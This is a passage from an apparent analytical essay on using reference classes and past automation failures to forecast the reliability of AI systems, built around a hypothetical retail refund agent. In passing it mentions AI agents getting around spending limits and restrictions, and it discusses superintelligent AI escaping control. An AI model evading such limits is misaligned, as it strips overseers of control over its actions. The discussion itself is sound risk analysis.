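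Their second test was about film revenue, and it comes closer to the problem of choosing a class. A reference class normally treats membership as all or nothing, so a film either counts or doesn't. Lovallo and colleagues used the degree of similarity instead. The simplest way to do this is to take a weighted average, in which a case that closely resembles the target counts for more. Suppose we want to predict the revenue of a small comedy and have three past films (the numbers are invented):

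| Past film | Revenue | Similarity to the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Small comedy | $20 million | 0.8 |
| Romantic comedy with a star | $60 million | 0.6 |
| Superhero film with jokes | $150 million | 0.1 |

The plain average is about $77 million. The weighted average is (0.8 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 150) / 1.5, or about $45 million. We didn't have to decide whether the superhero film belongs in the class, because its low weight limits its effect on the answer.

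Lovallo and colleagues found that their similarity-based method forecast film revenue better than regression models, the standard tool for such predictions. In the McKinsey podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says the researchers picked 40 films by genre, actors and story line. People then rated how similar each was to the new film, based on only a poster and a line or two of description. Adding these ratings to the usual variables, such as budget, gave an average error of 25%.

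Lovallo says he told a film studio head that he could cut the studio's forecasting error by 75%. That figure is much less well supported than the 25%, because it rests on the studio head's remark that his forecasts were off by 100% on average. His examples were films he expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which are misses of 50%. The studio head also said that the studio compared a new film with one earlier film, or at most two. He declined Lovallo's help because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films.

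Weighting by similarity makes the choice of class less all-or-nothing but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to pick the 40 films and decide what "similar" means. Most people have seen enough films to have a rough sense of which features affect ticket sales. It is less clear that they could rate how similar an AI agent is to a clerk in the respects that affect the agent's error rate.

### The Good Judgment experiments

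The largest experiments on teaching people to use reference classes come from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for some of 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered several principles, including the use of comparison classes, another name for reference classes.

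The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a missile test at 70%, and so the chance of no test at 30%. If the test takes place, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, the score is 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 on every yes-or-no question.

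| Year | Average score without training | Average score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest. On yes-or-no questions, moving from 0.42 to 0.38 is like giving the right answer a probability of about 56% every time instead of 54%. But the gains appeared in all four years, and the training took only an hour. Because the researchers assigned people at random, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the improvement.

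It is much harder to say which part of the training caused the improvement. In the first year, a third group took a different course, on scenarios, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work, and imagine the best and worst cases. That approach is closer to a careful inside view, and the group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about comparison classes. Trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year compared with 1.9 for the untrained group, and forecasters who updated more were more accurate.

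In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the principles by asking trained forecasters to tick boxes for the ones they had used. Forecasts accompanying the 580 explanations marked "comparison classes" scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with at least one box ticked. This was the best result for any of the ten principles, and the gap is far larger than the effect of the training as a whole.

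That is a reason to doubt that comparison classes caused all of it. Forecasters chose when to use one, and they presumably did so when a good class was available. If someone asks whether a country will hold an election on schedule, past elections come to mind at once and the answer is probably easy anyway. The forecasters who ticked the box may also have been better forecasters in general, and one strong forecaster could have supplied many of the 580 explanations. (The paper labels these scores as standardized, which should allow for the difficulty of each question. But its other standardized averages for that year are close to zero and these aren't, so it is hard to tell how much difficulty the adjustment removed.)

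Another row of the same table shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Explanations marked "post-mortem analysis" (drawing lessons from past forecasts) had by far the worst average, 1.04. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong, and they don't conclude that post-mortems harm accuracy. A similar selection effect, in the opposite direction, could partly explain the good result for comparison classes.

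### What forecasters wrote

The boxes forecasters tick are also an unreliable record of how they reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues call this evidence "far from decisive" and examine what forecasters actually wrote. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the training experiments.

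Researchers trained a statistical model on pairs of explanations in which one used a comparison class and the other didn't. The model used words such as "year", "last", "average" and "between" to give each new explanation a score from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so it was a usable but rough detector of comparison classes.

In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, those whose explanations scored higher for comparison classes were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.18). In the Good Judgment data, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 cases, each covering one forecaster for one year. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of classes is associated with about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and 10% in the Good Judgment data. In the fourth year of Good Judgment, the text scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared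 with 0.15 for the ticked boxes. The correlation between the two measures was 0.29, which suggests that many people ticked the box without writing about a class, or wrote about one without ticking the box.

So the link between comparison classes and accuracy doesn't depend on forecasters' self-reports, but it is still only a correlation. The Good Judgment figure pools untrained individuals, trained teams and "superforecasters", the top performers whom the project grouped into special teams. Superforecasters used more comparison classes and were more accurate, but they also wrote longer explanations and cited more sources. In the 2019 data, weighing opposing considerations predicted accuracy about as well as using comparison classes did (0.20 against 0.18). Using comparison classes may therefore be one of several habits of careful people.

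The detector also can't distinguish good classes from bad ones. Karvetski and colleagues illustrate the outside view with a forecaster who was asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer and noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. That fact is a sensible starting point, but it could support several base rates. One could count launches per month since 2017, since Kim Jong Un took power, or only during periods of negotiation with the United States. The detector would presumably give explanations using any of these three base rates about the same score.

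### Asking language models for base rates

With language models, researchers can change one instruction and leave everything else the same. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a probability. The others added an instruction, and a few of these were about reference classes:

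- "Base rate first" told the model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case.
- "Frequency-based reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.
- "Multiple reference classes" told the model to think of different classes, estimate a probability for each, and combine them according to how informative they were.

The study used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how much each prompt changed the score, and a negative change means better accuracy. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and the simpler one didn't.

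| Prompt | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

None of the three reference-class prompts made a statistically significant difference in the main analysis. In the simpler analysis, the first two prompts gave a statistically significant improvement, but the third, which asked for several classes, did not. The significant gains were small, at less than a tenth of the average score.

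The study shows that telling these models to consider several classes didn't help them much. The gap between "base rate first" and "multiple reference classes" is 0.007 in both analyses, which is about the size of the sampling error in either figure and too small to conclude that one class is better than several.

The prompt on Bayesian reasoning made forecasts clearly worse in both analyses. It also told the model to start from historical data, and then to revise the probability after each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of such updating without being able to do it properly. A sensible starting point evidently helps little if the adjustments are bad. In a second study, which added two models trained to reason at length, a prompt that asked for both the base rate and the frequency in 100 similar cases gave no significant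 improvement.

All six models date from 2024, and more capable ones may respond differently. The six also had only their training to draw on. Telling forecasters to use a base rate should help more when they can look up how often something has happened than when they have to recall it.

### Using a class and choosing one

These studies give moderately good evidence that people forecast better when they use some reasonable class than when they use none, but very little evidence on how to choose among reasonable classes. The training experiments compared people who had learned about classes with people who hadn't, and the text analysis detected whether a class was present. Only the film study and one of the 38 prompts came close to addressing which cases to count.

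An example from Chang and colleagues shows why the two findings are easy to confuse. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found none. Chang and colleagues say the agencies should have considered a base rate, and they give three:

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Base rate |
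|---|---|---|
| All countries | Nuclear weapons | 8 of 194, or 4% |
| All countries | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 26 of 194, or 13% |
| Countries in the Middle East | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 3 of 18, or 17% |

Any of these base rates should have made a nearly certain analyst reconsider, so in that sense it hardly matters which one the agencies had used. But the highest is four times the lowest, and none of them accounts for Iraq's own history. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class of governments that had recently used them would probably have had a much higher rate. That class would have been a better match in mechanism but led to a worse forecast. Knowing the answer now makes it easy to prefer the low base rates.

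Walker asked Kahneman how to choose the scope of a reference class. Kahneman replied that he was no longer the expert and that Flyvbjerg would probably advise picking more than one. If the classes' statistics disagree, "you need to do some more thinking", and if they agree, the forecast is probably about right. Kahneman added that superforecasters often look for more than one class.

The advice to investigate when classes disagree seems clearly good. When the retailer's managers find that clerks err on 2% of requests and payment software on one in 10,000, the gap gives them reason to ask which of the agent's failures each class covers. Treating agreement as reassurance is less safe. In the bus example, two classes gave the same breakdown rate by coincidence, and both were misleading. Classes can also agree because they share a flaw. Three sets of records from supervised clerks may all give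 an error rate of 2% without showing how often an unsupervised agent errs. Agreement is more reassuring when the classes differ in their likely weaknesses.

Researchers could directly test how to choose a class by giving forecasters the same questions and randomly assigning each person the base rate of a broad class, a narrow one, or both. The results would show when a narrow class's closer match makes up for its having less data. They might also show whether people forecast worse when they can pick the class themselves.

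### How far the results apply to AI

The conditions of these tournaments were quite favorable to reference classes. To begin with, the questions resolved quickly. In the 2019 tournament, Karvetski and colleagues report, a question stayed open for 97 days on average, and the Good Judgment questions mostly closed within a year. Kahneman told Walker that people who forecast the distant future succeed so rarely that "it's hardly worth talking about". He thought that some trends could be extrapolated safely, but that on more complex questions, in a period of rapid change, "you really have no business, I think, forecasting". A claim about how the refund agent will do next quarter is well within the range that researchers have tested. A claim about models five years from now isn't. (The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a later section discusses, did ask about AI over much longer periods.)

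Organizers also choose questions whose answers are in doubt, since a question that everybody gets right can't be used to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In their analysis of the 2019 data, Karvetski and colleagues dropped forecasts made when the crowd already gave the correct answer a probability of about 95% or more. Success on uncertain questions shows that someone can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, it is almost no evidence of how well they estimate the chance of very rare events, which would include an agent's most serious mistakes.

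Most of the questions were also about familiar kinds of events, such as whether a stock index would fall by 10%, a strong earthquake would strike, or a president would appoint a prime minister. Each case was new, but there were long records of similar ones. An author quoted in strategy+business defends reference class forecasting for large projects. The author admits that precedents are hard to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies", but replies that most big projects are new only to the place where they are built and use technology that others have already tried. That is true of a railway, and partly true of the refund agent if other retailers have already used the same model for similar requests. It is much less true of a frontier model that can do things no earlier model could.

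Tournament forecasters also had an incentive to look for the class that predicted best, because the organizers scored them only on accuracy. People who argue about AI usually have other aims as well. A company that sells refund agents would like to compare them with payment software, and a manager whose staff would lose their jobs would rather compare them with the kiosk. If either of them picks the class that makes their case look strongest, the evidence that forecasters do better with comparison classes gives us no reason to trust the resulting estimate.

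## Judging arguments from the failures of simple automation

The manager who opposes the refund agent because of the phone line and the kiosk could be making either of two arguments. The first is that if the company couldn't get a simple phone menu to work, it won't get a far more complicated system to work. The second is that when a company hands work to a machine, however good, its staff stop paying attention and nobody listens to the customers. She may not have separated the two, but they need different evidence, and the second is much easier to defend.

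### More complex machines, or the same people

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the argument about machines in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker 2016). (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, seems to be a joke.) Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list failures of AI systems since 1959 and generalize: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." General AI could work in any domain and would do everything that narrow systems do, so they expect it to fail in all the same ways and in new ones. They also predict that failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable.

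But a system that can fail in more ways doesn't necessarily fail more often. A clerk can make nearly every mistake the kiosk could, such as misreading an order number, and many that it couldn't, such as losing her temper with a customer. She may still get fewer refunds wrong. Greater ability can also remove old failures. A digital assistant on the list, from 2011, was told to "call me an ambulance" and began addressing the user as Ambulance. Current language models interpret that request correctly.

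Defense analyst Paul Scharre makes the argument about people in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which describes how the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the error, but it performed badly, as it had in many exercises. The battery couldn't fire without a human operator's approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

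On April 2, another battery reported a missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in a mode where it would then fire by itself. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Psychologists and engineers call uncritical trust in a machine's output automation bias. Scharre made the same point to Breaking Defense about the driver in a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, saying that if the person in charge has stopped paying attention, there is only "the illusion of human judgment". The argument applies to both a car and a missile battery, which have little in common as machines, so it doesn't depend on how the machine works. Scharre also argues that automated systems are brittle because they do exactly what their programmers told them to. In a footnote,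 Scharre exempts future general AI from this second argument because it might adapt to new situations, but expects it to bring other, more serious problems.

To judge which argument the history of automation supports, we need to know why particular systems failed. The cause could be a fixed rule applied to an input nobody had foreseen, a confusing interface, or an organization that ignored warnings.

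### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents and covers a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the most detail.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam about a hundred times stronger, which was safe only if a turntable had moved a target and a filter into the beam's path. In March 1986, the Tyler accident happened as follows:

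1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, moved the cursor back and changed the entry to "e".
2. The program had already begun to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It checked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed her correction.
3. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays.
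4. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and indicated that the patient had received *less* than the prescribed dose.
5. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said the machine couldn't overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

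All three causes contributed. The program's rules didn't account for fast typing. The interface displayed a meaningless code and a false reading, and operators were used to harmless stoppages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL also dismissed warnings. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier.

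The Therac-25 was more dangerous than the older Therac-20 mainly because it had no independent safeguard against a software bug that both machines contained. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited prescriptions in odd ways kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, but nobody was hurt, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-25 relied much more on software. AECL had replaced many such circuits with software checks, and its safety analysis had left out programming errors. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that more complex machines fail more.

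### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, explains how the firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012.

The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg, which reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August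 1, the flag activated Power Peg on that server, and there was no longer a counter to stop it. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

A fixed rule had run in a situation that nobody had foreseen, but Knight also missed chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The main monitoring screen didn't show the trading limits or warn anyone when the firm exceeded them. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

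Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million ten months earlier, when a trading desk kept using data from a test. The firm fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu supplied Britain's Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. Subpostmasters, who ran the local branches, entered their transactions in it. When the cash in a branch didn't match Horizon's figures, the Post Office tended to blame the subpostmaster. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015.

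The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults in Horizon, though not all affected branch accounts. One bug had effects from 2000 to 2010. In the main judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) published among its evidence, the judge found that Horizon didn't alert subpostmasters to such faults and that some went undiscovered for years. A subpostmaster with a shortfall therefore couldn't tell whether a bug or a theft had caused it.

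The judgment also describes how the Post Office handled complaints. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for answers about one subpostmaster's case, and a manager called for an urgent review. Later the same day, the manager told the same staff to "stand down". The judge could think of no justifiable reason for this. That month the board approved a strategy that described the organization's IT as "not fit for purpose", while its lawyers were telling subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the likeliest cause of shortfalls. (The account of who knew what is still incomplete. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, reported in July that the inquiry's five remaining volumes were some months from completion.)

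Bugs in Horizon caused the initial errors, but the worst harm came from how the Post Office treated the system's figures. If it had responded to unexplained shortfalls by checking the software, the same bugs would have led to corrections and annoyance, and probably far fewer convictions.

### Which causes carry over to AI

The first step in testing a reference class was to compare mechanisms, which here means comparing an AI system with each cause of these accidents separately.

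Older software often fails because a fixed rule meets an input nobody foresaw. Leveson and Turner say that coding errors like the Therac-25's are fairly unusual in computer-related accidents, and that more often the designers left some situation out of the requirements. Such omissions explain many of the kiosk's failures. If a parcel arrived soaked at a neighbor's house, the customer may have found no button for it. The refund agent can read an email about the soaked parcel and usually work out what the customer wants, although nobody wrote a rule for that case. The kiosk's failure rate is therefore weak evidence about the agent's.

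This doesn't show that the agent is reliable, because flexible systems fail in other ways. Pan and colleagues contrast older expert systems, whose rules people could inspect, with generative models, whose reasoning may be unsound even when the answer is right. An agent might invent a return policy, which a kiosk can't do. It might also find a way around a spending limit. Recent incidents, covered in a later section, show agents getting around restrictions. The agent also issues refunds through ordinary software, where a forgotten flag could still cause thousands of duplicate payments. The record of older software therefore remains relevant to that part of the job.

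Arguments from misplaced trust carry over to advanced AI much better, because the people who supervise AI are much like those who supervised the Therac-25. Trust usually builds when a machine is right nearly every time and its mistakes are hard to see. A more accurate machine may therefore make the problem worse. Language models also write fluently, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

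In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision becomes harder as automation improves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considers factories and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work while a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they can't work out how to automate. Several problems follow:

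- *Skill.* People lose skills they don't use. An operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when he has to take over, and something has usually gone wrong by then, so he needs more skill than usual.
- *Knowledge of the situation.* Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that.
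- *Attention.* Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- *Judgment.* If a company uses a computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

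Bainbridge also notes that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they gained from running it by hand, but their successors never will. A refund agent could therefore do well for its first few years partly because former clerks are checking it, and the company might mistakenly credit the agent alone. Bainbridge recommends practice on simulators, some hands-on work in each shift where possible, and automatic systems that fail obviously. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practice.

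Most of this applies to the refund agent, though not equally. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals. A clerk who reads and approves refunds has more to do, so she may stay alert for longer, but she can still fall into the habit of approving everything. The point about judgment is weaker for refunds than for nuclear reactors, because a clerk with enough time can look up the policy and check a decision. It becomes stronger if the company uses AI for work that its staff can't do themselves.

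A habit of ignoring complaints also carries over to the new system, because it depends on the organization. If the retailer took a year to act on complaints about its phone line, and the same department will receive complaints about the agent, that delay is direct evidence of how the company will respond. The manager's argument would be stronger if she relied on the complaints file and didn't mention the technology. Such habits can persist after the machines are replaced. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups as well.

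Still, automation does not always fail when people hand work over to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system. It concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and rules. It adds that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible when people are under stress. Scharre notes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns. So a forecast should depend on how the company plans to supervise the agent, and the best reference class would be organizations that supervised automation in a similar way.

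Blaming the operators can also hide earlier mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that several military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, originated in software design decisions made decades earlier, when contractors wrote the programs with little input from the people who would use them. To avoid the same mistake, the retailer can have its clerks try out the refund approval screen before it buys anything.

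Every copy of a program has the same faults, and this feature of the machine itself also carries over to advanced AI. Scharre points out that different people in the same situation often decide differently, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. A Small Wars Journal article contrasts the Patriot's misidentification in 2003, which was confined to one battery, with a fault in an AI model, which would recur wherever that model runs. Engineers call it correlated failure when several components fail together because they share a cause. If the agent misunderstands the refund policy, every customer with that kind of request may get the wrong answer, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding leaves the company with one clerk to correct.

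### The missing denominator

The accidents above show how automation can fail but not how often, and a longer list wouldn't help, because incident lists don't record how much the systems were used. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list 16 failures and see an exponential trend in them. Ten of the 16 come from 2015 and 2016, but by then far more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it. The same list could have appeared whether AI systems were becoming more or less reliable. It also includes only the first failure of each kind, so it doesn't give the total number of failures either.

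One entry shows how the list leaves out successes. For 2016, it records that a champion-level Go program lost a game, but not that the program won the other four games of the match against one of the best players in the world.

Lists also leave out failures. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the medical device regulator heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. We therefore can't tell from an incident list whether the true rate is higher or lower than it seems. In the Horizon case, the judge said that counting the bugs' effects precisely would require yearly figures on how many accounting corrections the Post Office had issued because of them. Those figures didn't exist for most of the system's life. In many of those years the Post Office issued over 100,000 corrections, but nobody could say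 how many were due to bugs.

We can roughly estimate the Therac-25's accident rate. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. The first victim's prescription worked out to about 33 sessions. If the average patient had 20, which is a guess, the machine had given about 10,000 treatments there, and two accidents would be about one per 5,000 treatments. But Tyler had two of the six known accidents and only one of the eleven machines. If the other clinics were equally busy, the overall rate was closer to one in 18,000. That is still a terrible record for a machine that could kill people, but it explains why an operator could work for years without seeing an overdose and believe the machine was safe.

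The Patriot has a better-documented exposure. US units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. As Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports, nine of these engagements successfully countered ballistic missiles, and the other two hit friendly aircraft. Scharre gives two further denominators, and the rate depends heavily on which one we use:

| What we count | Exposure | Rate of friendly shootdowns |
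|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Flights by coalition aircraft | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Chances for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft | millions | about 1 in a million or less |

All three rates describe the same two accidents. A commander who wants to know whether to trust the system when it is about to fire should use the first figure, 18%, though with only 11 cases its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. A pilot who wants to know the risk of a flight should use the second. The third is closest to an error rate per decision, because in nearly all those cases the system correctly left the aircraft alone. Someone can therefore make automation look dangerous by quoting the first figure or safe by quoting the third.

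Even these rates come from a system that people discuss because it shot down friendly aircraft (a later section covers this kind of selection). Automation that works attracts much less study, so the Patriot is a poor basis for estimating a rate for automation in general.

A rate also describes a particular version of a system. The Horizon judge accepted that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust than its predecessors, partly because the Post Office had found bugs in live use and fixed them, but refused to treat that robustness as evidence about the older versions. Early failures may likewise be weak evidence about a later version. If the retailer scrapped its kiosk after three months, the manager has seen only the period when such systems usually work worst.

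### When one failure is too many

Someone who argues from past failures can reply that the rate doesn't matter if a single failure would be intolerable. It is then enough to show that the failure is possible, and even a perfect record so far would not be sufficient evidence of safety. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that a superintelligent system might cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, so its safety measures would have to succeed every time, and they think no safety measure can. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues similarly that society will depend on AI in every kind of situation, so a method that works in most of them "will surely fail".

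This reply does refute the claim that a failure can't happen, which AECL made. It is also a good reason to have a backup that works when everything else has failed. One commenter on the post compares such a backup to the floor under a nuclear reactor that is shaped to spread out melted fuel if all the cooling systems fail. The reply can also justify not building something. Bainbridge says that nobody should build a process that can go wrong within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

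The reply doesn't support any claim about frequency, so it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It also doesn't apply to routine refunds, where some mistakes are tolerable. If each use of a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a million uses carry a total risk of about one in a thousand. That may still be too high, but judging that requires an estimate of the risk per use.

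A past failure used to show what is possible must also be the kind of failure the argument is about. The Therac-25 shows that people can trust a false reading and kill a patient. None of the 16 failures on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list involved people permanently losing control of a machine. That might happen with a much more capable system, but the case for it has to come from an argument about such systems, and the failures of simple automation add very little to that case.

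The reply is also of little help when every option can fail. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list the false alarm as an AI failure, and Scharre uses it to argue for keeping a person in charge. But another officer might have believed the warning, so a disastrous mistake was possible with a person in charge too. To choose between a machine and a person when both could make an intolerable mistake, we have to estimate which is less likely to make it.

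## Judging arguments from the successes of complex software

The manager who supports the refund agent points out that the checkout's payment software is very complex and almost never loses a transaction. Its low failure rate is poor evidence about the agent, because payment software never has to interpret an email. The manager could make a better argument from how complex software became dependable. No single person understands the whole of an operating system, a telephone network or an airliner's flight control software, but engineers made these systems dependable by building them carefully and repairing the faults that turned up. AI systems are also too complex for one person to understand, so perhaps engineers can make them dependable in the same way.

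Arguments from the successes of complex software make a claim about future AI systems, so the relevant record is how the software's failure rates changed between early and later versions. These arguments hold only if the methods that lowered those rates also work on AI.

### The turbojet comparison

The best-known version, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is about engines. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview given while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he responds to the fear that a superintelligent AI would escape control as soon as someone turned it on. He compares this to supposing in 1960 that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. Making airliners very safe, he says, took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing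 a reliable one takes expertise.

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes LeCun as saying that worrying about superhuman AI today is "like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". He expects the work to be hard and accepts that early mistakes could injure people, as road and air accidents did, but says such mistakes "will not wipe out humanity".

LeCun claims that repeated repair will make AI safe and that we will survive the mistakes we make in the meantime. The history of jets gives some support to the first claim, but it can't support the second, because a jet crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, however badly the engineers did their work. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation safe. That process worked because each crash left people alive to investigate it and fix other aircraft. People can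 also investigate and fix a refund agent after it pays the wrong customer. LeCun and his opponents disagree about whether people could do the same after a superintelligent system fails, so he can't settle the question by comparing AI with jets.

Engines are also easier to make reliable than software in one important respect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can build a physical part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, and then expect it to cope with normal use. This works because such parts behave continuously. Software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, and engineers usually can't find these by increasing a single stress. So ordinary software is a better reference class for AI than turbojets.

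Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has made a version of the argument based on method. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes him as saying that "we'll get there" by adopting safety practices common in other engineering fields. Achiam wants hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

Pan and colleagues are more cautious. They think established reliability methods still provide a usable foundation for AI, but engineers have to reinterpret several terms. A stress might be a reworded request or a corrupted database, a repair might mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions, and exposure might be the number of tool calls. Their argument doesn't show that AI will become reliable, but it identifies what someone would have to measure to find out.

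### How complex software became dependable

Developers of critical software start with a written specification. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to state which ones it covers. The specification for the retailer's payment software might require it to charge a card exactly once for the amount on the screen, even if the connection drops.

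Engineers divide a complex system into parts that interact in few and simple ways. Johnson and Butler argue in the NASA paper *Design for Validation* that nobody can accurately analyze a system's reliability without this division. For example, if the code that prints receipts has no access to the code that charges cards, a bug in the receipt code can't cause a double charge. Littlewood and Strigini particularly recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems.

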